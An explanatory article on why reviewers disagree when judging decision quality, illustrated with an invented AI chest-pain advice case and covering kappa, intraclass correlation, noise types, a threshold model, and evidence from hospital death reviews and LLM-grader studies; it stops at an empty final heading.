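# Ambiguous cases and unreliable reviewers: reading disagreement when decisions are judged

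## What can a disagreement between reviewers mean?

Decision-quality review means judging whether a decision was sound given what the decision-maker knew at the time, regardless of the outcome. Hospitals review the care of patients who died, and AI developers ask clinicians to review their systems' medical advice. Because one person's opinion is a weak basis for a judgment, the organiser usually asks several reviewers, who often disagree.

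In an invented case, a man of 54 tells an AI system that he has had a dull ache on the left side of his chest since yesterday. He moved furniture at the weekend, the ache gets worse when he presses on it, and he takes a tablet for high blood pressure. The system advises him to stay at home, take a painkiller, and call an ambulance if the pain spreads or he becomes breathless. Three clinicians read the exchange and judge whether it was acceptable to keep him at home given the information the system had, regardless of whether he later had a heart attack. Two say yes and one says no.

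### Six causes of a split verdict

The dissenting clinician may have read too fast and missed the remark about pressing on the ache, which points towards a strained muscle. Her verdict is then a lapse, meaning a verdict that the reviewer would withdraw if shown what she overlooked or misread. The lapse may just as well be the majority's, since both of the others could have missed the blood pressure tablet.

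Or all three reviewers read everything, and each puts the chance of a dangerous heart problem at about 2 in 100. Two of them accept home advice up to a risk of 3 in 100, while the third accepts it only up to 1 in 100. The threshold is the point on a scale at which a verdict flips, and a reviewer's standard is where that reviewer consistently puts the threshold. Such habits can be strong. In one of the 14 studies of physicians' decisions reviewed in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025), some physicians ordered many interventions and others few, regardless of the case, the prognosis and even the benefit they themselves expected from treatment.

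A reviewer may also disagree with her own earlier judgment. In another of the 14 studies, surgeons answered questions about the same 19 test cases at different times, and in 12 of the cases at least a fifth of the answers changed. A clinician might say no when tired and yes the following week, without having missed anything either time.

Missing information can split reviewers too. Suppose they aren't told whether the man's ache comes on when he climbs stairs. One reviewer assumes he would have mentioned it if it did, and another assumes nothing. If the system also lacked this fact, the gap is part of the decision they are judging, and they should consider whether the system should have asked him. If the organiser cut an earlier message that contained the fact, the reviewers are judging a different case from the one the system faced.

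The remaining two causes are easy to run together. Suppose that the clinicians work to a written standard under which home advice is acceptable when the risk of a dangerous heart problem is below 2 in 100, and that the best possible estimate for this man is 1.9. His is a borderline case, meaning that its true position lies close to the threshold. One clinician estimates 1.7 and another 2.2; their readings hardly differ and their verdicts are opposite. (Disagreement rises near a threshold even among careful reviewers, in a way that a simple formula describes.)

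In a second version of the case, the risk is 6 in 100, far above the threshold, but the man has written that he will not go to hospital because nobody else can look after his disabled wife. The standard does not specify whether "acceptable" advice is the medically best advice or the best advice that he will actually follow. One clinician thinks the system should have insisted on hospital, while another thinks that advising him to stay home, with strict warnings, was the most it could achieve. This case is underdetermined, meaning that the available facts or the agreed standard do not determine a single answer.

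Borderline and underdetermined cases are both commonly called "ambiguous cases", but they are settled in different ways. A more precise estimate of the risk would settle the borderline case but not the underdetermined one, which would be settled by rewriting the standard to cover patients who refuse hospital. Moving the threshold to 3 in 100 would make the borderline man's case clear, but it would make some other patient's case borderline.

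People who manage annotation, the labelling of data for training and testing AI systems, have drawn up similar lists. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) derived theirs, in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, from 132 publications and ten interviews. They separate error (the annotator did not follow the instructions) from ambiguity (the instructions do not determine the label), impossibility (the data do not determine it) and subjectivity (it depends on the annotator's values or assumptions). Their fifth source, identity, covers labels from the wrong kind of annotator, such as an AI model used in place of the people whose preferences the task was meant to collect. This category is useful where model graders, AI models acting as reviewers, replace clinicians. Borderline cases have no clear place in the scheme, because the instructions and the data do determine the answer, even though it is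 hard to see.

*Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) evaluates AI on the records of patients with a blood cancer. A senior haematologist settled the disagreements between two annotators and sorted them into categories. One category was for ambiguous questions or evidence, separate from annotator errors, and another was for cases in which both annotators were right but had answered at different levels of detail. The chest-pain reviewers could also disagree in this last way if one judged the whole reply and the other judged only the sentence about staying at home.

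### Measuring how much reviewers disagree

Raw agreement, the percentage of cases on which two reviewers give the same verdict, flatters them when most cases fall into one category. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the share of cases on which the two agree, and P_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each verdict. Suppose two clinicians review 100 pieces of AI advice. Each calls 90 acceptable and 10 unacceptable, and they give the same verdict on 86. By chance they would both answer "acceptable" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both "unacceptable" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so P_e is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If each clinician had called half of the advice unacceptable, the same 86% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.72. A low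 kappa can therefore result as much from the mix of cases as from the reviewers. James (2026) calls this problem the kappa paradox in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to such measures.

Where reviewers give scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between cases. Suppose clinicians score the acceptability of each piece of advice from 0 to 10, and the variance is 4 between cases, 1 between reviewers' average scores, and 3 in the unexplained remainder. The ICC is 4 / (4 + 1 + 3) = 0.5, so half of the variation reflects the advice and the other half reflects who judged it and when. James explains that the ICC has several variants. One measures only whether reviewers are consistent with each other, ignoring that some score higher than others throughout, and would give 4 /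 (4 + 3), about 0.57, on the same data.

Neither number shows why the reviewers disagreed. Both would be the same whether the 14 disagreements behind the kappa of 0.22 were lapses or borderline cases. Both measures usually describe agreement between different people, called inter-rater agreement. Intra-rater agreement, which compares a reviewer's verdict with her own earlier verdict on the same case, gives some information about the cause, but researchers seldom collect it. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported it.

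### Level, pattern and occasion noise

In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) proposed a way to divide the variation in judgments. They define noise as unwanted variability in judgments that ought to be the same, as when two doctors give different diagnoses to identical patients. It differs from bias, the error that judges share on average.

Level noise is variation in reviewers' overall severity, as when one judge gives longer sentences than another across the board. Pattern noise is variation in how particular reviewers respond to particular cases. In The Regulatory Review's *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023), Sunstein gives the example of a judge who is reluctant to award benefits for depression or anxiety but quite willing to award them for chronic pain, while a colleague leans the other way. The two judges could have the same average and still disagree often. Occasion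 noise is variation in one person's judgments from day to day, depending on mood, fatigue or hurry.

Strictly speaking, occasion noise is the transient part of pattern noise. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, which applies the scheme to radiation oncology, gives the formula system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise², where system noise is the total. If level noise is 3 points and pattern noise is 4, the total is 5, and removing every difference in severity would only reduce it to 4.

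The six causes do not match the three kinds one to one.

| Cause of the split | Kind of noise | What would remove the split |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse | Occasion noise if it is a single slip; lasting pattern noise if the reviewer always misreads that sort of case | Showing the reviewer what she missed |
| Different reviewer standards | Level noise | Agreeing on one threshold |
| A different answer on another day | Occasion noise | Averaging repeated verdicts |
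| Missing information | Pattern noise, where each reviewer fills the gap with a habitual assumption | Supplying the facts |
| Borderline case | None of its own; it turns small noise of any kind into opposite verdicts | A finer estimate, if one is possible |
| Underdetermined case | Mostly pattern noise, since reviewers' values differ | A more specific standard |

Pattern noise therefore contains both poor reviewing and legitimate differences over a question that the standard leaves open. A statistical analysis can show that a large part of the variation sits there without showing which of the two it is. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, ran into this with 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether an AI system's medical replies met written criteria. Differences in the physicians' severity, which is level noise, accounted for 2.4% of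 the variance, and differences between the criteria for 15.8%. The other 81.8% was pattern and occasion noise mixed together, and the two researchers could not separate them because no physician had judged the same case twice. (They label the 2.4% an "ICC", but it is the physicians' share of the variance and not the cases' share, so there a low figure is good news.)

The definition also counts variation as noise only if it is unwanted. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony argues that if two doctors give different diagnoses, at least one of them must be wrong. That is a fair assumption about a diagnosis or a borderline case, where a correct answer exists, but not about the man who refuses to leave his wife, because nothing in the standard makes either clinician wrong. In Prospect's *Signal failure*, a reviewer of *Noise* similarly asked why anyone should regard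 variation in judgment as noise and what the signal would be. Sibony and Sunstein partly concede this in their summary of the book, where they trace pattern noise to individuals' values, preferences and tastes. They still count it as a fault wherever an institution owes people consistency, and a patient might well agree that the advice he gets should not depend on who set the marking scheme.

### Two opposite mistakes

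The organiser who receives the two-to-one verdict may mistake an ambiguous case for bad reviewing, record the majority's answer, "acceptable", and send the dissenter for retraining. If the standard really didn't cover patients who refuse hospital, she did nothing wrong, and the next three clinicians to meet such a patient will split again. Harvey and colleagues describe a study of annotation managers who attributed all low agreement to error and rejected large numbers of annotators, which meant not paying them, although the instructions or the data were more likely at fault. Retraining can also hide the problem. Reviewers who learn which answer the organiser prefers will agree more, so kappa will rise and the gap in the standard will be harder to find. An AI system that sided with the dissenter will also lose marks for an error that nobody has shown it made.

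The opposite mistake is to treat bad reviewing as ambiguity. An organiser concludes that experts differ when in fact one clinician missed a sentence. The careless reviewer then goes uncorrected, and if the majority slipped, advice that should have failed is recorded as merely disputed. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) found such errors among items that a tolerant organiser would readily accept as ambiguous. Four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another, using 500 items that earlier annotators had already split over, and gave a reason for every label. At least a month later, the same four reread all the labels and reasons, including their own. On 188 of the 500 items, at least one label was discarded because the annotators who had given it no longer stood by it. Removing those labels raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, a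 relative of kappa. Some annotators may have changed their minds after reading a colleague's reason, so 188 is an imperfect count of lapses, and it leaves out lapses that annotators never noticed in their own labels.

The risk of each mistake depends on the task. In *ArabiGEE* (2026), a project to classify corrections of Arabic grammar, two annotators who had designed the categories themselves disagreed on 28% of 1,000 word pairs. They reviewed the disagreements together and attributed about 60% to oversights. Error explains a smaller share of disagreements when the task is to choose the better of two AI replies. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that in two large collections of such preferences, more than 30% of the examples contained a disagreement, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those. Judging advice to a man with chest pain resembles both tasks, because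 a reviewer can miss clinical facts, but those facts don't settle how much risk is acceptable. Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, called for theoretical work on what separates an error from a hard case, and noted that researchers had largely overlooked how to tell them apart in practice.

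## Why do careful reviewers disagree most near the threshold?

To tell an error from a hard case, an organiser needs to know how much careful reviewers disagree on hard cases. A simple model of a single judgment gives an estimate. Uebersax (1987), in *Diversity of Decision-Making Models and the Measurement of Interrater Agreement*, set out the general form of this model for psychiatric diagnosis, starting from signal detection theory, the study of how people pick out a signal from background noise. In his account, the chance that a clinician diagnoses a disorder rises with the severity of the symptoms, along a curve that is flat at both ends. Clinicians rarely disagree over the mildest and most severe cases, and most of their disagreement is over the cases in between, where the curve is steep.

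### The threshold model

Under the earlier standard, advice to stay at home is acceptable if the risk of a dangerous heart problem is below 2 in 100. A case's distance from that threshold is d, which is positive on the acceptable side. A man whose true risk is 1.2 in 100 has d = 0.8, and the borderline man at 1.9 has d = 0.1.

A reviewer cannot observe d. She reads the exchange and forms an impression, which equals d plus a random error. The errors average zero and follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, so about two-thirds of them are smaller than s. She answers "yes, acceptable" whenever d plus the error comes out above zero, and the chance of this is

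p = Φ(d/s)

where Φ, the normal cumulative distribution, gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84. A second reviewer with the same s, who has not seen the first verdict, also says yes with probability p. Both say yes with probability p × p and both say no with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), so they agree with probability

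p² + (1 − p)²

| d/s | Chance of a "yes" | Two reviewers agree | Three reviewers are unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 57% | 36% |
| 1 | 84% | 73% | 60% |
| 2 | 98% | 96% | 93% |

Cases on the unacceptable side behave in the same way, because swapping p and 1 − p leaves the sum unchanged.

Suppose the threshold is a risk of 2 in 100 and clinicians' risk estimates have a standard deviation of 0.4 in 100. Two clinicians will agree 96% of the time about a man whose risk is 1.2, 73% of the time about a man at 1.6, and 52% of the time about a man at 1.9, which is barely more often than chance. Their errors are the same size in all three cases and nobody has overlooked anything, but an error of 0.4 can reverse the verdict at 1.9 and not at 1.2. A panel of three judging a case exactly on the threshold will split two to one three times out of four.

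The formula depends on two assumptions that Agresti (1992) discusses in *Modeling Patterns of Agreement and Disagreement*, a survey of statistical models for raters. The first is that reviewers err independently of each other, which he considers reasonable when they work blind. The second is that the case and the reviewer affect the verdict separately, so no reviewer responds in a special way to particular kinds of case. The second assumption rules out pattern noise, so real reviewers will usually disagree more than the table predicts.

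Errors that all reviewers share break the independence assumption and can make reviewers agree on the wrong decision near the threshold. If the threshold is 2 in 100 and every clinician underestimates the risk by 1 in 100 in men under 55, their split verdicts will cluster around a true risk of 3 in 100, and they will usually agree, wrongly, that a man at 2.5 could stay at home. Uebersax distinguished the severity at which a patient really has the disorder from the severity at which diagnosticians change their answer. Uebersax (1989), in *Validity Inferences from Interobserver Agreement*, extended the approach to estimate accuracy from agreement, and warned that for some kinds of rating the result is only an upper bound.

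### Agreement fixes only a ratio

The agreement rate depends only on d/s, so doubling both d and s leaves it unchanged. Suppose one panel of precise reviewers, with s = 0.5, judges cases that lie 0.5 from the threshold. Another panel is four times as imprecise, with s = 2, and judges cases that lie 2 from the threshold. Both panels have d/s = 1, so both agree 73% of the time. Counting matching verdicts therefore cannot distinguish the panel with close cases from the panel with imprecise reviewers.

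Having each reviewer judge the same cases twice does not by itself show whether disagreement comes from close cases or imprecise reviewers. If a reviewer's errors on the two occasions are independent, her agreement with herself follows the same formula and gives the same ratio. The ratio becomes informative when one of its parts is held constant. If one panel judges two sets of cases, the set with less agreement is probably closer to the threshold. If two panels judge the same set, the panel whose members agree less is probably less precise.

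### Reviewers with different standards

Careful reviewers can disagree near the threshold even without random error. Suppose two clinicians estimate every risk exactly and never change their minds, but one accepts home advice up to a risk of 1 in 100 and the other up to 3 in 100. They disagree on every case with a risk between 1 and 3 in 100 and on no others. Each would give the same verdicts a month later, so intra-rater agreement is perfect. Discussing the facts of a case would not resolve the disagreement because they already agree on the facts.

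Differing standards affect the direction of disagreements. When two reviewers make random errors of equal size, each is the stricter one in about half of their disagreements, whereas a difference in standards makes the same reviewer stricter every time. Agresti divides agreement into two components: how well the reviewers can tell the categories apart, and whether one of them uses the categories differently throughout, for example by rating everything one step higher. Hutchinson (1993), in *Kappa muddles together two sources of disagreement*, argued that kappa responds to both and recommended the tetrachoric correlation, which estimates how closely two reviewers' underlying impressions match, regardless of where each draws the line. Suppose the two clinicians judge 100 cases, of which both accept 40, both reject 40, and only the lenient one accepts 20. Kappa is 0.62, but the tetrachoric correlation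 is 1, because a difference in standards explains every disagreement.

With few cases, it is hard to tell whether one reviewer is consistently stricter than another. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, report on two examiners who judged whether the eyes of 60 dogs were healthy enough for breeding. They disagreed on seven left eyes, and the same examiner was stricter on six. A standard test for this kind of imbalance gave a p-value of 0.059, so chance remains a possible explanation.

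### Lapses and clear cases

A lapse works differently from a small error of perception. A clinician who skips the sentence about breathlessness may misjudge a case however far it lies from the threshold. To add this to the model, suppose that on a fixed share λ of cases the reviewer's attention fails and her verdict is a coin toss. The chance of a "yes" becomes

p = λ/2 + (1 − λ) × Φ(d/s)

Even for the clearest acceptable case, p now stays below 1. Perception researchers know this ceiling well, and *Psychophysical measurements in children* gives the example of a 5% lapse rate, which limits correct answers on the easiest items to 97.5%. Here is the effect on two reviewers who each lapse on one case in ten.

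| d/s | Disagreement without lapses | Disagreement with 10% lapses each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 27% | 31% |
| 2 | 4% | 13% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 10% |

Lapses add no disagreement at the threshold, because a careful reviewer's decision there is already as random as a guess. Far from the threshold, lapses account for nearly all disagreement. An organiser will therefore find the least evidence of careless reviewing in the closest cases.

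The fixed rate is a simplification, since reviewers probably miss more in a record of 200 pages than in a short chat, and more at the end of a long session. *Psychophysical measurements in children* warns that the data alone do not show which wrong answers came from inattention, so the model gives only an expected number of lapses. In *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, subjects judged the rate of flashes or beeps. Errors on the easiest items tested can come from poor sensitivity or from items that were never easy enough, so the study counts as lapses only the errors that remain where the fitted curve has flattened out.

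### Why clustering near the threshold proves little

All the reviewers described so far would disagree mostly on close cases, so that pattern does not show that the cases are to blame. Both precise and imprecise reviewers disagree most near the threshold. Two reviewers whose standards lie on either side of the official threshold disagree only around it. Even careless reviewers disagree more often on close cases than on clear ones.

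Less precise reviewers disagree over a wider range of cases. With s = 0.4, clinicians agree less than 73% of the time only on risks between 1.6 and 2.4 in 100. With s = 1.5, that range is 0.5 to 3.5, and clinicians disagree 4% of the time even about a man whose risk is 5 in 100. The rate of disagreement on clear cases is thus a better sign of unreliable reviewing than the concentration of disagreement near the threshold, because precise and attentive reviewers who share a standard should almost never disagree on clear cases.

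In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) used this reasoning to test model graders, which read records of an AI agent's actions and decided whether it had broken a written safety policy. The researchers reworded the policy, had three annotators certify that each rewording kept the same meaning, and counted the verdicts that flipped. They expected some flips on ambiguous cases and treated any flip on a clear case as a measurement failure. For the four small models they tested first, between 18% and 43% of the flips fell on clear cases. When they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, and nearly all of the changes were from "unsafe" to "safe", as expected when the threshold shifts.

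The researchers sorted cases independently of the graders' behaviour. Each record in one of their collections had two human labels, one under a strict reading and one under a lenient reading, and they called a record ambiguous if the labels differed. In the threshold model, these cases lie between two standards. Only about a tenth of the collection was ambiguous, but the researchers sampled ambiguous and clear records in equal numbers to have enough of both. In the natural mix, clear cases would make up a larger share of the flips. An organiser should therefore compare the rate of disagreement among clear cases with the rate among close ones, because each group's share of all disagreements changes with the sampling.

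Explaining disagreement by the closeness of a case is circular if the disagreement is the only evidence that the case was close. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a model grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the better of two replies to each of 50 prompts, and repeated this ten times with settings meant to remove randomness. On 40 prompts all ten verdicts matched. On the other 10, about a third of the pairs of runs contradicted each other. The paper describes these 10 prompts as close calls, which is plausible, but it picked them out because their verdicts had changed. The results would look the same if the grader had malfunctioned on 10 easy prompts.

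Underdetermined cases are a more serious difficulty because they can look clear. The man who will not leave his disabled wife has a risk of 6 in 100, four points beyond the threshold. His case is clear on the risk scale, so the model predicts near-unanimity. But reviewers will split, because the standard does not settle whether they should judge anything besides risk. An organiser who relies on the model alone would mistake this split for a lapse. Disagreement on cases that look clear is a reason to reread them, because some will expose a gap in the standard.

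### How kappa moves with the mix of cases

Over a whole set of cases, agreement is the average of p² + (1 − p)², where p is the chance of a "yes" on each case, so it depends on how many cases lie at each distance from the threshold. Two sets with the same average chance of a "yes" can have different agreement rates. If every case has a 0.7 chance, two reviewers agree 58% of the time. If half the cases have a 0.5 chance and half a 0.9 chance, the average is still 0.7, but the reviewers agree 66% of the time.

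Kappa also depends on how far cases are from the threshold, as well as on how common each verdict is. Suppose two clinicians, whose precision stays the same, review three sets of 1,000 pieces of advice. One set contains clear cases at d/s = 2, half on each side of the threshold. The clinicians agree on 956 of them, and kappa is 0.91.

The next set is full of close cases. It has 800 cases at d/s = 0.5 and 200 at d/s = 2, again half on each side. The expected counts are:

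| | Clinician B: acceptable | Clinician B: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician A: acceptable** | 325 | 175 |
| **Clinician A: unacceptable** | 175 | 325 |

They agree on 650 cases, chance alone would give 500, and kappa is (0.65 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.30.

In the last set every case is clear, at d/s = 2, but only 10 of the 1,000 pieces of advice are truly unacceptable:

| | Clinician B: acceptable | Clinician B: unacceptable |
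|---|---|---|
| **Clinician A: acceptable** | 946 | 22 |
| **Clinician A: unacceptable** | 22 | 10 |

They agree on 956 cases, as many as in the first set. But each of them says "acceptable" 968 times, so they would agree about 94% of the time by chance alone (0.968² + 0.032²). Kappa is (0.956 − 0.938) / (1 − 0.938) = 0.29.

An organiser who had only the kappas of 0.30 and 0.29 might not see that the last two sets posed different problems. Reviewers agreed on 65% of cases in one set, where the cases were hard, and on 96% in the other, where they were easy. Neither kappa reflects any change in the reviewers, whose kappa was 0.91 on the balanced set.

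The low kappa for a rare verdict at least partly reflects a real problem, though critics of kappa tend to regard it as an artefact. Each clinician wrongly fails about 2% of the 990 sound pieces of advice, and these 22 or so false alarms outnumber the 10 real failures. When one clinician calls a piece of advice unacceptable, the other agrees only 10 times in 32. If the purpose of the review is to find rare bad advice, this matters more than the 96% overall agreement. Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting agreement on each verdict separately. In their study of dogs, the two examiners agreed on 53 of the 60 left eyes, but the agreement index was 94% for verdicts in favour of breeding and only 22% for verdicts against it.

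Uebersax calculated how the case mix alone changes kappa for diagnosticians who correctly classify 80% of patients with a disorder and 80% of those without it. Kappa is 0.36 if half the patients have the disorder and 0.17 if one in ten does. He warned that a researcher who applied the conventional labels, "fair" for the first value and "slight" for the second, could discard a useful procedure. He concluded more broadly that many combinations of response curve and case mix produce the same kappa, so nobody can infer the quality of the reviewing from kappa alone.

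Other reliability measures have the same weakness. The ICC in the earlier example was 0.5 with a variance of 4 between cases, but it would fall to 0.2 if the same reviewers scored a more uniform set with a variance of 1. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, found a similar problem with KR-20, which measures how consistently the items of a checklist rank the responses. In simulations that held a model grader's error rate at 4.72%, KR-20 rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the responses became more varied in quality. A grader with twice the error rate of another could also get nearly the same coefficient, 0.457 against 0.451, if the responses it graded were more varied. Zhu advises evaluators to report the spread of the cases next to any such ratio.

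### What a graded scale would show

A threshold can turn a small difference between reviewers' estimates into a complete disagreement, and it can hide a larger difference. The clinicians who estimated 1.7 and 2.2 for the borderline man differed by half a point and gave opposite verdicts. Two clinicians who estimated 2.2 and 7 for another patient would differ by almost five points but give the same verdict.

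Graded scores also distinguish close cases from imprecise reviewers. If two reviewers make independent errors with spread s, the difference between their scores has a spread of √2 × s, or about 1.4s, however close the case is to the threshold. Reviewers on the precise panel (s = 0.5) would typically differ by 0.7 points and those on the imprecise panel (s = 2) by 2.8 points, although both panels agree on 73% of verdicts.

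In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two model graders compared pairs of answers to 29 questions 50 times each, and separately scored every answer from 1 to 10. When they had to choose a winner, on average 13.6% of the choices went against the grader's own majority. Some questions never produced a flip, and a few came close to a coin toss. The scores for the two answers in a pair differed by an average of only 0.19 points for one grader and 0.36 for the other, and many of the questions with almost no difference in score had unstable winners, as the model predicts. But the study is small, the answers were chosen to be evenly matched, and the scores averaged above 9 out of 10, which leaves little room for a difference to show. One of the graders also favoured the answer it saw first, so presentation order may have caused some of the flips.

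When reviewers sort cases into ordered levels, weighted kappa counts small disagreements less than large ones. James describes the common quadratic version, which counts a two-level disagreement four times as heavily as a one-level disagreement. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), raters scored AI models built for maps and satellite data on how easily others could obtain and run them. All their disagreements were between levels 2 and 3, which they resolved by discussion. Weighted kappa was 0.912, well above unweighted kappa.

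Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, use this distance to diagnose errors, attributing an error of one level to ambiguity at the boundary and an error of two or more to a misunderstanding of the concept. The model supports this only in part. Small random errors are unlikely to produce a large gap, but a one-level error can also come from a reviewer who rates everything one step too high, or from a careless reviewer using a scale with only three or four levels.

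Reviewers who use a graded scale still have to give a verdict, since the man must either stay at home or go to hospital, but a rating and a verdict together are more informative than either alone. If two clinicians both put his risk at 2 in 100 and only one accepts the advice, they have different standards for acceptable risk, and rereading the exchange more carefully will not change either verdict.

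## Where did disagreement lie in reviews of deaths and adverse events?

Reviews of hospital deaths can be used to check the threshold model, because in several studies two or more physicians judged the same death against an explicit threshold. The physicians read the patient's record and rated the death's preventability, meaning they estimated how likely it was that better care would have averted it. Some studies also covered adverse events, which are injuries caused by medical care rather than by the disease.

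Preventability ratings measure something slightly different from decision quality. A doctor can make a bad decision about a patient who would have died anyway, and a reviewer should then rate the death as not preventable. Reviewers also know how the case ended, and physicians tend to judge care more harshly after a bad outcome, as Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2016) point out in *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*. The studies are therefore better evidence about how reviewers disagree than about how well they judge decisions.

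### A scale with close calls in the middle

*Ranking Hospitals Based on Preventable Hospital Death Rates* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2019) compared 23 studies, 13 of which used a six-point scale and counted a death as preventable from grade 4 upwards. The wording below is from the Canadian Adverse Events Study, as adopted in the trial protocol *Evaluating processes of care and outcomes of children in hospital (EPOCH)*. The counts are from *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues, 2015), whose reviewers used a similar scale to grade 3,400 deaths in 34 English hospital trusts.

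| Grade | Evidence that the death was preventable | Deaths in the English study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Virtually none | 3,061 |
| 2 | Slight to modest | 115 |
| 3 | Not quite likely (less than 50/50, but "close call") | 101 |
| 4 | More than likely (more than 50/50, but "close call") | 74 |
| 5 | Strong | 45 |
| 6 | Virtually certain | 4 |

The English wording of grade 3 was a little further from the line: "possibly avoidable but not very likely". (Readers who compare studies should also check which way the numbers run. On the Royal College of Physicians' version, which *Consequences of the emergency response to COVID-19* reproduces, 1 means definitely avoidable and 4 means less than 50:50.)

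Reviewers were usually cautious when they judged a death preventable. Of the 123 deaths they put in that category, 74 had grade 4, the lowest grade that counted. If Hogan and colleagues had also counted grade 3, the preventable share would have risen from 3.6% of deaths to 6.6%, and if they had required at least grade 5, it would have fallen to 1.4%.

Two reviewers independently judged 486 of the English deaths, and their kappa for whether a death was preventable was 0.45. If 3.6% of this sample was preventable too, the reviewers agreed on about 96% of deaths, almost always that the death was not preventable. But when one reviewer called a death preventable, the other agreed only about 47% of the time. Given the confidence interval for kappa, 0.24 to 0.66, that 47% could be anywhere from about a quarter to two-thirds.

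Cutting the scale at 50% can miscount preventable deaths even when reviewers agree. Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015), in *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review*, imagine 100 deaths that each had a 60% chance of being prevented. Better care would have saved about 60 patients, but the threshold counts all 100 deaths. If each death had a 20% chance, better care would have saved about 20 patients, but the threshold counts none. They recommend averaging the reviewers' percentages instead. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues doubt that the percentages can be used this way. They see no evidence that the ratings do more than rank deaths, so a death rated 40 is judged more preventable than one rated 20, but this does not necessarily mean that four in ten such patients would have lived.

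### How much came from the case, the reviewer and the rest

The 2016 study by Manaseki-Holland and colleagues separates the sources of disagreement most clearly. It used two existing collections of reviews, one British and one American. In the first, 22 hospital consultants made 653 reviews of 191 deaths among patients over 65 admitted with breathing problems. In the second, 13 physicians made 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven hospitals for military veterans. Reviewers rated each death's preventability twice, first on a five-point scale from "definitely yes" to "definitely not", and then as a percentage.

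The researchers divided the variation in the ratings into real differences between deaths, differences in reviewers' overall severity (level noise), and a residue of everything else.

| Reviews | Case | Reviewer | Residue |
|---|---|---|---|
| British, five-point scale | 27% | 14% | 58% |
| British, percentage | 27% | 9% | 64% |
| American, five-point scale | 23% | 17% | 60% |
| American, percentage | 22% | 7% | 71% |

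The case's share is also the ICC of a single review. An average of several reviews is more reliable, and the standard formula for an average of k reviews is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the ICC of one review. With r at 0.25, it takes 12 independent reviews of a death to reach 0.8, the level the researchers wanted for a decision about an individual case. (The ICC depends somewhat on the method of analysis. The 2019 comparison lists 0.34 from the original analysis of the American reviews.)

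Reviewers differed modestly in severity. If every British reviewer had been equally severe, the ICC on the five-point scale would have risen only from 0.27 to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.58), or 0.32. Most of the disagreement was in the residual, as it was when physicians graded an AI system's medical replies for HealthBench. Here too, no reviewer rated the same death twice, so the residual can't be split into pattern noise and occasion noise. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, a hospital committee reviewed its own cases a second time. Its agreement with its earlier findings was good on whether an adverse event had occurred, but only fair on whether the event was preventable.

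The training gives some reason to think that lapses were a minority of the remaining disagreements. Reviewers practised on sample records, and the trainers tried to make sure that any differences were matters of opinion, and did not arise because someone had misunderstood the form or overlooked something elsewhere in the record. They did not try to make the reviewers agree. But training took only a day in America and a day and a half in Britain, and the researchers did not go back to check how many of the disagreements were lapses.

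In three of the 628 British reviews, a reviewer ticked "definitely preventable" but put the chance of prevention at 0%, 4% or 5%. The researchers compared these answers with other reviewers' ratings of the same deaths, attributed them to momentary confusion and removed them. Looking for such contradictions would not catch a reviewer who overlooked a drug error and then gave two consistent answers.

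Comparing the two scales showed that reviewers also disagreed about what the categories meant. On average, they moved from "uncertain" to "probably preventable" at about 50%, but the British reviewers differed considerably in how they matched percentages to categories. Two of them could therefore agree on the chance and still choose different categories.

Manaseki-Holland and colleagues then estimated how an average reviewer would rate each death if reviewers made no errors. This correction narrowed the middle half of the British percentages from 3–28% to about 7–18%, while the median barely changed, from 10% to 11%. About 9% of the original ratings were "probably" or "definitely" preventable, but after the correction fewer than 1% of deaths fell in those categories.

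This result counts against the idea that the split verdicts came from deaths close to 50%, because very few deaths lay there. More often, a split arose when one reviewer gave a much higher rating to a death that the typical reviewer would have put at 10% or 20%. In the threshold model, s was so large that a death's distance from the threshold made less difference than it should. An ICC of 0.27 implies that the standard deviation of single ratings around a death's position was about 1.6 times the standard deviation of the positions themselves.

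The correction is limited because it takes the average reviewer's opinion as the truth, and because models of this type usually assume that the cases follow a bell curve on the underlying scale. Under that assumption, the estimate for a rare death from an obvious blunder, with only three or four reviews, is pulled towards the estimates for ordinary deaths. The finding of "almost none above 50%" is therefore partly a consequence of the model.

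### Why a rare verdict attracts false alarms

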